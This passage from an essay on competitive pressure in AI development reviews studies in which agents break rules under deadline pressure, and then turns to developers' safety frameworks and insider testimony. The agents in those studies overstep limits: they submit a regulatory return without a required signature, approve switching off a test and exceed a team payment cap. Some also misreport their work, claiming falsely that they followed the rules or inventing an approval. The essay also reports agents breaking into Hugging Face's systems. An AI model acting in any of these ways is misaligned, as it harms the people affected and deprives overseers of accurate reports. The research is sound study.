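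Extra chances do not explain this increase, because the violation rate hardly changed when the software restarted the agent without telling it to continue. Half of the additional violations happened before any reminder. The agents had seldom overlooked the rule, since its text had appeared in front of them before 98 percent of the violations. Similarly, when Li and colleagues asked models to judge their own runs afterwards, the models recognised 83 percent of their violations as unethical.

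Breaking rules can also make an agent look better at its job. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) reports that GPT-4o satisfied 71 percent of the safety checks under low pressure and 55 percent under high pressure, while its success rate rose from 61 to 69 percent. Asking the model to review its plan for violations did not help. Keeping signs of urgency away from the part of the system that made the plan helped somewhat. This reduced the fall in Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety score from about 22 percentage points to 12, although GPT-4o improved much less.

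The studies used different tasks and measures, so the useful comparison is within each row:

| Study | What changed | Rule-breaking before | Rule-breaking after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sehwag and colleagues | Up to 12 pressure messages | 18.6% | 46.9% |
| Lee and colleagues, rule in a document | Instruction to finish | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| Lee and colleagues, rule stated by the user | Instruction to finish | 4.7% | 8.5% |
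| Li and colleagues | Target made mandatory | 29.2% | 33.5% |
| Jiang and Tang, GPT-4o only | Low to high pressure | 28.9% | 45.5% |

### Newer models, and tests that they may recognise

Many of the models in these studies are old, and leading models have since become much better at resisting pressure from people. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), leading models passed at least 93 percent of tests that checked whether they would resist unsafe pressure or report misconduct. Open-weight models resisted the pressure in 75 percent of tests.

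The leading models still fail when they decide for themselves that a rule does not matter. In one task, a surgeon asked the agent to give an electric shock while the patient still had a guide wire in a vein. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol refused, but in 89 percent of their runs they then told someone to remove the wire so that they could give the shock, which is also against the team's protocol. In a programming task, Claude Opus three times approved a teammate's decision to switch off a faulty test, although its instructions ruled out any change to the tests. It always refused when switching off a check could have hurt somebody.

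Li and colleagues compared nine models with their predecessors and found that the newer model had a lower violation rate in five cases and a higher one in four. The rate rose from 6.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to 21.2 percent for GPT-5.5. Several of the other changes were so small that they could be due to chance.

These rates don't predict how often an agent will break rules at work. The researchers wrote the tasks so that obeying the rules means falling short, whereas most real tasks have an honest solution. Small changes in the setting can also change the rate substantially. When Li and colleagues asked agents to check whether experimental results met a statistical threshold, the agents cheated in 66.7 percent of runs if the results were for a journal article and in 4.5 percent if they were for a grant renewal. An average over 40 such tasks therefore depends heavily on which tasks the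 researchers chose to write.

A model may also recognise that it is in a test. The results will understate the danger if the model then behaves better than usual, and overstate it if the model treats the test as a puzzle with no real victims. The password researchers could avoid a similar problem by posing as a client, but an agent that can inspect its surroundings may notice that the company, its staff and its customers are all invented.

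### When an operator's priorities become an instruction

These experiments suggest that competing goals can cause accidents in a way that older theories did not need to cover. Before the *Challenger* launch, schedule pressure could take effect only if managers overruled their engineers. An operator can give its priorities to every copy of an AI agent at once, in one sentence. The operator does not have to overrule anyone, so it may never learn that its target conflicts with a rule.

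The sentence that creates pressure can sound routine. Lee and colleagues told agents not to stop until the task was "fully done", and they note that guides to writing instructions for agents recommend this sort of wording. A developer can also train a model to have the same tendency, as OpenAI had done with the agents in the Hugging Face incident, but Lee and colleagues did not test such models.

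Operators can use the same route to make agents safer. When agents were instructed to finish the task, they broke rules in 43.6 percent of runs if the rule was in a document, but in only 8.5 percent if the user stated it along with the task. Without the instruction to finish, the rate for rules in a document fell only to 32.2 percent. Stating the rule with the task therefore reduced violations far more than removing the pressure did, much as mentioning security had more effect than raising pay in the password experiments.

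However, an operator cannot state every rule each time, and the person who assigns a task may not know which rules apply. General instructions to resist pressure are easier to write but less dependable. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), appeals to urgency pushed every model's compliance with the rules towards zero when the agents had no such instruction. When they had one, Qwen 3.5 Flash always followed the rules, but Llama 4 Maverick followed them at most a quarter of the time.

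Operators may also struggle to find out what their agents have done. In a sample of runs from Lee and colleagues' experiment, Google's Gemma 4 26B falsely reported that it had followed the rules after 12 of 20 violations. Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B added a false note that the finance chief had approved a regulatory return by e-mail, submitted the return without the finance chief's required signature, and presented the approval as fact in its final report. A manager who relied on that report would have seen that the target was met and would have had no near miss to investigate.

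Teams of agents can break a limit without any single agent doing so. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found widespread trade-offs between success and compliance in such teams. *EAIR* (2026) gives a small example from simulated customer service. Each agent could approve payments of up to $20, but the team had to keep its combined total for the quarter below $40. Under mild pressure to meet their service targets, the agents paid out $62.83 on average. Under strong pressure, with warnings from a manager, they paid out $71.96 and met the targets no more often. The total exceeded the cap in 48 of 60 runs, and in 47 of those, several agents had made payments that were each within the rules.

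## What AI developers' own documents show about their goals

The experiments with AI agents suggest that one sentence can determine which of two goals an agent puts first. Developers also put their priorities in writing, in mission statements, company charters, stock-market filings and safety frameworks. Each company chooses its own wording, so these documents are poor evidence of its motives. But they are dated, so anyone can compare a developer's promises from one year to the next.

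### Missions and corporate forms

OpenAI (2026) restates in its public policy agenda that its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that Anthropic has to balance its shareholders' interests with the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. Although neither mission mentions profit, a developer could still use either one to justify moving quickly, because if it expects its models to help cure diseases, it can treat every month of delay as a loss to humanity.

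Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, an American type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. OpenAI's business has had the same legal form since October 2025. The law protects directors who give up some profit for safety, but does not specify how much. Both are Delaware companies, and in Delaware only shareholders with a large enough stake, not the people an accident might hurt, can sue over how directors balance these interests.

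Each company also has a second body meant to protect the mission. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's business. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that its directors would consider only the mission, and not shareholders' returns, when deciding on safety and security. Anthropic has the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company and appoint directors to its board. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the Trust can request an outside review of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers. But the board decides on changes to the policy and only has to consult the Trust.

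The founders of both companies evidently expected profit and safety to conflict, or they would not have set up such a body. The managers in Vaughan's account of NASA, by contrast, saw no conflict.

### Spending, valuations and the need for releases

*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over the next five years. Investors valued Anthropic at nearly $1 trillion when it took its first formal step towards a stock-market listing in June 2026, according to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*. By September, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to list at valuations of several trillion dollars. Mills writes that they face pressure to keep offering better models to justify those valuations and keep customers from switching to cheaper open-weight models.

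Money already committed does not obviously give a developer a reason to hurry. The State of AI cites a report that Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month for computing power through 2029. Anthropic would owe that money whether it released its next model this month or a month later, so in the simple testing model the bill does not change *R*, the revenue lost by waiting a week.

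Large financial commitments still give developers other reasons to release models. A developer with high fixed costs runs out of cash sooner if its revenue stalls. Computing power it has already paid for earns nothing while idle and loses value as better chips appear. Investors who paid a high price did so partly because they expected future models, so a long delay gives them a reason to sell.

Safety work uses computing power that developers could otherwise use to serve customers or train models. In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that its new system for monitoring AI agents needed about 20 percent as much computing power as running the models it monitored (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026).

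Stock-market filings could reveal more about these pressures. On 1 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the document a company must file before it sells shares to the American public. The draft's risk section did not become public with the announcement. A public S-1 must describe the main risks to investors, and a developer might include the risk that its safety commitments will delay products or drive customers away. Investors can sue over misleading statements in an S-1, so such a warning would carry more weight than a public relations statement. It would still be weak evidence of a real conflict, because lawyers list many remote risks as a precaution. The accounts would be more useful, since they could show how long the company can afford to go without a new model.

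SAN expects a stock market listing to make Anthropic choose between putting shareholders ahead of its mission and creating a class of shares with extra votes, but also to make it less dependent on Google and Amazon for money. Older injury statistics suggest that these changes could affect safety in opposite ways. Caskey and Ozel found more injuries at firms that narrowly met their earnings forecasts, and pressure to meet forecasts would be new for Anthropic. Cohn and Wardlaw, however, found fewer injuries when firms had more cash.

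### Governments that want both speed and delay

In September 2026, President Trump wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and repeated that he would not slow AI down. Developers had already adjusted to this attitude. In February, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had rewritten its safety policy partly because policymakers had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, while discussions of safety had gained little ground at the federal level.

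Yet in June 2026 the same administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a short list of trusted partners first, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during this preview. The request followed talks with two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology. Stan reports that the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

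The two positions are compatible if the government's goal is national advantage. A model that finds security flaws benefits the country that has it first, but endangers that country once its adversaries have it too. A government with this goal may be much less cautious about accidents unrelated to national security, such as a model giving patients bad advice. A developer can also lose the government's favour by setting its own limits, as Anthropic found in its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses.

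An official request to delay also changes how much a developer loses by waiting. If the government asks every leading developer to delay, none of them falls far behind the others, but if it asks only one, that developer's rivals gain customers in the meantime.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which tests and safeguards must come before it trains or releases a more capable model. These frameworks started as voluntary documents, but California, New York and the European Union have since adopted rules that call for them. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document on how its practices fit the California and EU rules, and kept its own framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

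### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then commitments, in September 2023. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

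Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that promise. Anthropic now has one list of safeguards it plans to introduce whatever its rivals do, and a more ambitious list it recommends to the whole industry. It writes of the second list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Besides the political climate, Anthropic gave two reasons for dropping the old structure. First, its tests had not shown clearly how risky its models were. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.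 RAND, a research organisation, had described the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic added that it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but that this would have defeated the purpose.

An Anthropic executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The original promise was therefore weaker than many people had thought.

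Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good. Neither promise applies to a close race against careless rivals. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the danger comes from close races when everyone knows how capable the others are. A revision in April 2026 added that Anthropic might also pause in other situations.

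In return, Anthropic accepted new duties to explain itself. It must publish a risk report every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead largely by citing risks that other developers already create, it must compare its safeguards with theirs, and both the board and the Trust must approve the report. Anthropic can still lower its standards, but these duties make it harder to do so quietly.

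### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. According to Fortune (2025), that version barred the release of any model that presented more than a "medium" risk. The second version, from April 2025, allows OpenAI to release a model with "High" capability for severe harm once safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk remaining after safeguards, while the new label describes what the model could do without them.

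OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the revision as bringing stronger requirements, and in some respects it did. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, welcomed the new framework's attention to models that might misbehave while OpenAI was using them internally. But it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI did not state how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, saying that persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm and needed solutions across society.

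OpenAI's revised *Preparedness Framework* also has a new clause that lets the company lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a highly capable system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune reported that critics objected to the clause, including Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks.

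The three conditions are real limits, but if every developer had such a clause, they could all lower their safeguards toward those of the least careful one. Rivals also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions, where the three conditions do not apply. Whenever OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other developers' models.

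Google DeepMind took a similar position in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, writing that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Its chief executive, like Anthropic's, has since suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators.

### What OpenAI's text binds it to do

A safety framework can appear strict without committing the developer to any particular decision. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) classifies the provisions in the framework's second version by how strongly they call for action. The weakest only allow an action, stronger ones encourage or request it, and the strongest demand it.

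Coggins and colleagues found that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires no evaluations. It requests them for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. That leaves 21 of the 24 categories in a widely used list of AI risks without priority, although OpenAI tests for some of those risks outside the framework. The chief executive or a delegate appoints the Safety Advisory Group, sets the evaluation budget and may reject the group's advice or decide without it. The board can reverse these decisions, but Coggins and colleagues doubt that it would, because it tried and failed to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, to account in 2023.

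Coggins and colleagues were almost certain to reach their main result because they treat the framework as "nothing more than a PDF file", and by that standard no voluntary policy could demand anything. They also weaken their case by stating, based on a May 2024 announcement, that Altman co-leads the board committee that oversees safety. He left the committee that September. Their account of who can overrule whom is more useful. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, OpenAI has given safety to a separate group without giving that group control over the release.

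The people who carry out a framework also matter. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

A company can behave better than its rules require. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework, in Astra, an upcoming model. It slowed development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It also paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. The chief executive could have overruled the Safety Advisory Group, but OpenAI accepted the delay. In September,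 it shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI did not fully follow the framework. In 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but on 18 August 2026 the update was still only planned. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the Critical level. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for each stage from research to public release.

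### Do revisions follow safety findings or rivals?

Barkett and colleagues proposed a test of whether developers are learning or drifting. If developers are learning, their revisions would follow new safety information and refine or tighten their thresholds. If deviance is becoming normal, revisions would follow competitive events, make the language more permissive, and establish clauses about competitors more firmly. They did not run the test themselves. The table applies it to six revisions, using the companies' stated reasons.

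| Date | Change | Direction | Reason given | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic allows six months between full assessments instead of three, and adds a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Mixed | Frequent tests had crowded out thorough ones | Learning |
| April 2025 | OpenAI adds its clause on rivals | Looser | A rival might release a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Pressure |
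| May 2025 | Anthropic drops sophisticated insiders from the threats that one of its security standards must cover | Looser | Few employees could steal a model | Unclear |
| February 2026 | Anthropic ends its promise to pause and adds risk reports | Mixed | Unclear tests, politics and rivals | Both |
| April 2026 | Anthropic lets the Trust request outside reviews | Stricter | None | Unclear |
| August 2026 | OpenAI extends monitoring and promises a new framework | Stricter | A security incident and Astra's test results | Learning |

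The clauses on competitors fit the pressure explanation best. Anthropic turned a warning in earlier versions of its policy into the main argument for the policy's new structure, and OpenAI added a clause where, according to Fortune, there had been none. Other parts of the same documents fit the learning explanation. Anthropic revised its thresholds for biological weapons and automated research in May and July 2026 after finding problems with the definitions, and OpenAI tightened its rules after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Developers seem to be learning about the risks while giving themselves more freedom to respond to rivals.

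The May 2025 revision suggests a cause that the test leaves out, which is that a company has most reason to change a rule when the rule is about to constrain it. Anthropic narrowed the security standard in the same month that it first had to apply it, and no new finding or rival's launch is needed to explain that timing. Anthropic's argument may still have been right. It expected attacks to come mainly from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and stricter protection against a few employees would not have stopped those. The February 2026 rewrite was timed similarly, as Anthropic wrote that it wanted to restructure the policy before its models reached the higher levels.

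The date of a revision is not enough to show whether a developer was acting on what it had learned or on competitive pressure, because competitive events are so common. Suppose a developer has three rivals that each release four models a year at random times. The chance that at least one release falls within the 30 days before any given date is about 63 percent. Most revisions would therefore come within 30 days after a rival's release even if competition had no influence on them. Safety findings are also frequent, so a developer can nearly always point to a recent one.

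The reasons in the table have a different weakness, because the companies supplied them, and a developer under pressure has an incentive to describe a looser rule as a lesson learned. Six revisions from two companies are also too few for statistical comparison. Internal drafts would be much better evidence, because they could show whether staff proposed a change before or after a rival's launch, and whether anyone had calculated what the old rule would have cost.

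### Whether restraint by one developer helps

Anthropic's main defence is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It argues that if one paused while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. OpenAI also wants developers to slow down together, and its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes combining collective action by the leading developers with government measures that change their incentives.

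The argument is strongest for deliberate misuse. If five developers offer equally capable models and only one blocks requests for help with a cyberattack, the attacker can use any of the other four. The careful developer loses customers, and the total danger hardly changes.

Accidents are different, because one developer's accident does not replace another's. Suppose each of five developers has an independent 5 percent chance per year of losing control of its AI agents and causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster per year is about 23 percent. If one developer reduces its risk to 1 percent, that chance falls to about 19 percent, even if the other four change nothing. A rival's poor security is therefore no reason for a developer to weaken the containment of its own agents.

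Anthropic could reply that a developer that paused to reduce its risk would fall behind and be replaced by a less careful one. Whether that happens depends on how long the pause lasts and whether rivals respond. OpenAI remained a leading developer despite a two-week pause in training and the "great cost and delays to frontier research" that it attributed to its new security standards, but a year-long pause might end that position. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that can watch each other may both keep to a safe pace. A developer gives its rivals less reason to hold back if it announces in advance that it will stop waiting once it loses its lead.

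Any developer, including a careless one, can believe and argue that it is the responsible company whose place at the front makes the world safer, and outsiders have little way to check. Coggins and colleagues take OpenAI's clause on rivals as support for the view that, without outside regulation, developers will give up safety to compete. Anthropic partly agrees, writing that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough.

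## Interviews with AI workers and testimony from insiders

People who check AI products can describe what happens when a check threatens a launch, which published policies seldom do. Some have given researchers anonymous interviews, and others have spoken under their own names, usually after leaving their jobs.

### Ethics staff at technology firms

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019 about "responsible AI", meaning work on fairness, accountability and similar concerns. They started with people they could reach and asked them to recommend others. Eleven of the 26 volunteered for this work on top of their official jobs, and 14 did it alone.

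Most interviewees described organisations that acted only under outside pressure, especially bad press. Some got their managers' attention by asking what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to go into use.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Many of the others declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Interviewees said their colleagues were mostly friendly and wanted to help, but companies often did not act on the interviewees' recommendations. The interviews suggest three main reasons.

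Senior managers set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations, and product managers decided how to use the time before launch. Teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained a model, when a major change would have delayed the launch. An interviewee whom the researchers call Sam recalled "pressure to get this thing out" but no hostility. Reviews went better when they began at the design stage. Carpenter and colleagues described a similar last-minute rush at the FDA.

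**Product metrics.** Companies judged staff on revenue, user numbers or clicks, and Rakova and colleagues heard that appraisals left out responsible-AI work. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that staff will neglect work that appraisals leave out. "James", an intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged, had to look for proof that the company would lose more money by leaving its product unchanged than by restraining it. He never saw strong enough evidence.

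Barkett and colleagues lacked inside evidence of a reversed burden of proof. James's account is evidence of this kind, but he was one intern, and his employer made its money from engagement, not from selling access to models.

Most of the ethics staff could not stop a launch, so they relied on persuasion. "Kate" avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told product teams that she was there to help them make a better product. This approach works only for hazards that customers would notice. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships that persuasion depended on. James, for example, had three managers in three months.

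"Dave", who had started the ethics programme at his previous company, left because he expected to have to tell teams to cancel a product just before launch, and to have no protection if the teams objected. He also found that product teams often feared that ethics work would make their models less accurate, although in his experience it did not. People can therefore neglect safety because of a mostly imagined conflict between goals.

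Some companies did better. A small minority of Ali and colleagues' interviewees described compulsory impact assessments at the start of a project and a committee that had to approve sensitive uses. They usually liked the system. Rakova and colleagues also found a few organisations that paid people for the work and held teams to their promises. A company can therefore change these conditions without giving up its commercial goals.

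Contented staff can also be mistaken about their company. "Siva", a director, told Ali and colleagues that his company was well managed and that ethical problems rarely surfaced, but academics had repeatedly criticised the algorithms in his part of the company for racial bias.

Both studies recruited participants partly through personal recommendations, which tends to bring in people who know one another and share views. The studies also mostly concern unfair products at large companies, and the interviews predate developers' safety frameworks. They are therefore better evidence about how launch dates and metrics affect reviewers in general than about how today's developers handle the risk of a catastrophe. Most of the available evidence about how they handle that risk comes from people who have spoken publicly.

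### Departures from OpenAI in 2024

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had publicly promised it a share. In a post reproduced in *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, Sam Altman wrote that Leike was right that "we have a lot more to do" and that OpenAI was committed to doing it.

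Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on research into the risks of AGI, and that communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. He said that his concerns predated November 2023, when the board fired Altman and soon took him back, but that the removal of three safety-minded directors "sealed the deal". He added that he had not seen what happened behind the scenes. Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, also gave limits on publishing as one reason for leaving that year.

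Two former members of Leike's team described weak security at OpenAI. William Saunders told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that for long periods he or hundreds of colleagues could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. Leopold Aschenbrenner had said earlier that he sent the board a memo about security. According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he received an official warning for the memo, and the company later told him it was a major reason for his dismissal.

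The immediate precursor to the dismissal was a document on safety and security that Aschenbrenner had shared with outside researchers. He called such sharing "totally normal at OpenAI at the time". In *OpenAI #8*, Zvi cautioned that this was only Aschenbrenner's side of the story, though OpenAI had not responded to it after more than a week.

### Departures in 2025 and 2026

Later critics put more of the blame on the race between developers. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that even if one developer wanted to act responsibly, others could cut corners to catch up. His argument is close to the reasoning in the race models.

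On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" and cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety (Huamani, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. The speaker of the New York City Council then asked him to testify on 5 October at a hearing on AI safeguards (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026).

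The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) notes that Coxon had worked on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Leike was complaining about his own team's computing budget, whereas Coxon had no safety team to defend. But Leike's claim is much easier to check, because OpenAI's records would show how much computing power his team received. Coxon's claim concerns the top priorities of two companies, which no single record could establish.

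Joe Benton, a safety researcher who left Anthropic, said that AI development was outpacing work on safety and transparency (Lawson, 2026, *Former Anthropic Safety Researcher Warns AI Race Could Become ‘Uncontrollable’*).

### The dismissals of October 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the non-profit that OpenAI had asked to investigate it independently. When the *Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissals on 1 October, OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information.

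The three replied a week later in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny working with outsiders beyond what their jobs required, and give an account of each case:

- Korbak tried to follow the company's policies on outside contacts, but OpenAI was still writing the relevant ones during the investigation. He said separately that OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR.
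- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models "monitorable", so that people can follow a model's reasoning and notice trouble. He kept his managers informed, discussed the work with directors and executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's e-mail account for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it did not. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

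They also deny giving *The Information*, a technology news site, the material for an article about less monitorable models, and say the article damaged their own work. They argue that unclear rules and abrupt dismissals make the remaining staff afraid to speak, and they ask OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside auditors a permanent place in the company. They do not claim in the letter that OpenAI fired them for raising safety concerns, but Balesni wrote on X that he believed it had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

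OpenAI responded on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It said that the breach of trust went beyond what the three had disclosed, that the decisions to fire them "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", and that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI also praised the researchers' willingness to challenge ideas, agreed that the industry had to keep models monitorable, and said that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

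OpenAI did not publish the details. It told the journalist Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the incident (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

The two sides disagree about facts that documents could settle, such as what the policies said when the messages went out and what the messages contained. Without those documents, outsiders cannot tell who is right. Both could be partly right, because someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a developer has good reasons to protect details that attackers or rivals could use.

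Even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals, the cautious choice for remaining staff is to say less if they cannot tell which contacts with outside experts are allowed. Aschenbrenner's 2024 account concerns the same question of what staff may share, since he too said that he had shared a document in a way that was normal at the time. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by publishing clear rules for working with outside safety organisations, which the letter also requests.

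### How reliable insiders are

People who resign in protest are not a random sample of staff. Suppose one in ten safety employees at a company thinks it neglects safety, and those critics are nine times as likely as the others to speak publicly. Half of the public statements will then be critical, as they would be if half the safety employees were critics and both groups were equally likely to speak. Public testimony can therefore reveal a particular problem, but it cannot show how many employees think there is one.

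Agreements that keep former staff silent can also hide problems. OpenAI used to ask departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, expecting to lose most of his family's wealth, so it is hard to argue that he spoke out for money. OpenAI dropped the terms in May 2024 after the press reported them. The next month, current and former employees of leading developers published an open letter, reprinted by VentureBeat, that called for a right to warn the public. Two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, later asked OpenAI how it protected whistleblowers, citing a discrepancy between Altman's public comments and reports of the company's conduct.

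Some critics have interests of their own. Leike joined Anthropic, a direct competitor, soon after leaving OpenAI. Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts attract more attention when people worry about AI. But when former OpenAI employees signed an open letter in 2025 opposing the company's plans to restructure, the organisers pointed out that none of the signatories worked at Anthropic, according to the journalist Goldman. Employees who stay at an AI company also have interests, since their pay and shares depend on its success.

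Agreement between witnesses is more convincing when they could not have influenced one another. Saunders and Aschenbrenner both described weak security, but they had worked on the same team. The three dismissed researchers wrote their letter together, so it counts as one account. The two interview studies are closer to independent, because different researchers carried them out about three years apart. In both, interviewees said that deadlines crowded out review, that metrics favoured the product, and that staff had to rely on persuasion.

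The technology newsletter Platformer described a longer cycle at Meta, Google and OpenAI in *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. A company favours its safety team for a while, then commercial incentives take over and the team gradually loses its funding. Some members speak out, and the company dissolves the team and announces that safety is now everyone's job. This fits what James said about reorganisations. However, journalists hear most about safety teams that end badly and rarely report on those that keep their funding for years.

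People with a grievance against a developer give some of the best testimony in its favour. Korbak and colleagues, whom OpenAI dismissed, write that until then its staff could disagree openly about safety and were encouraged to consult independent experts. They count the company's work with outside auditors among their proudest achievements, and Balesni understood that senior people supported his work on monitoring. They had little reason to flatter OpenAI, although praising its earlier culture strengthens their complaint that the culture was changing.

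Staff who remain often have concerns and voice them. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition on pacing AI development. Kokotajlo told Mills that current employees of AI companies had invited him to speak about his safety research, and that they keep asking one another, "Should we stop? Are we the good guys?" A company that tolerates such discussions is more open than the harshest accounts suggest, but its employees may still lack the authority to delay a release.

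Almost all of this testimony was given afterwards, when a resignation, a dismissal or an accident may have changed what people remember as important. The e-mails in which employees warned OpenAI's executives about testing are especially valuable evidence because they were written before the event.

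## The 2026 Hugging Face incident at OpenAI

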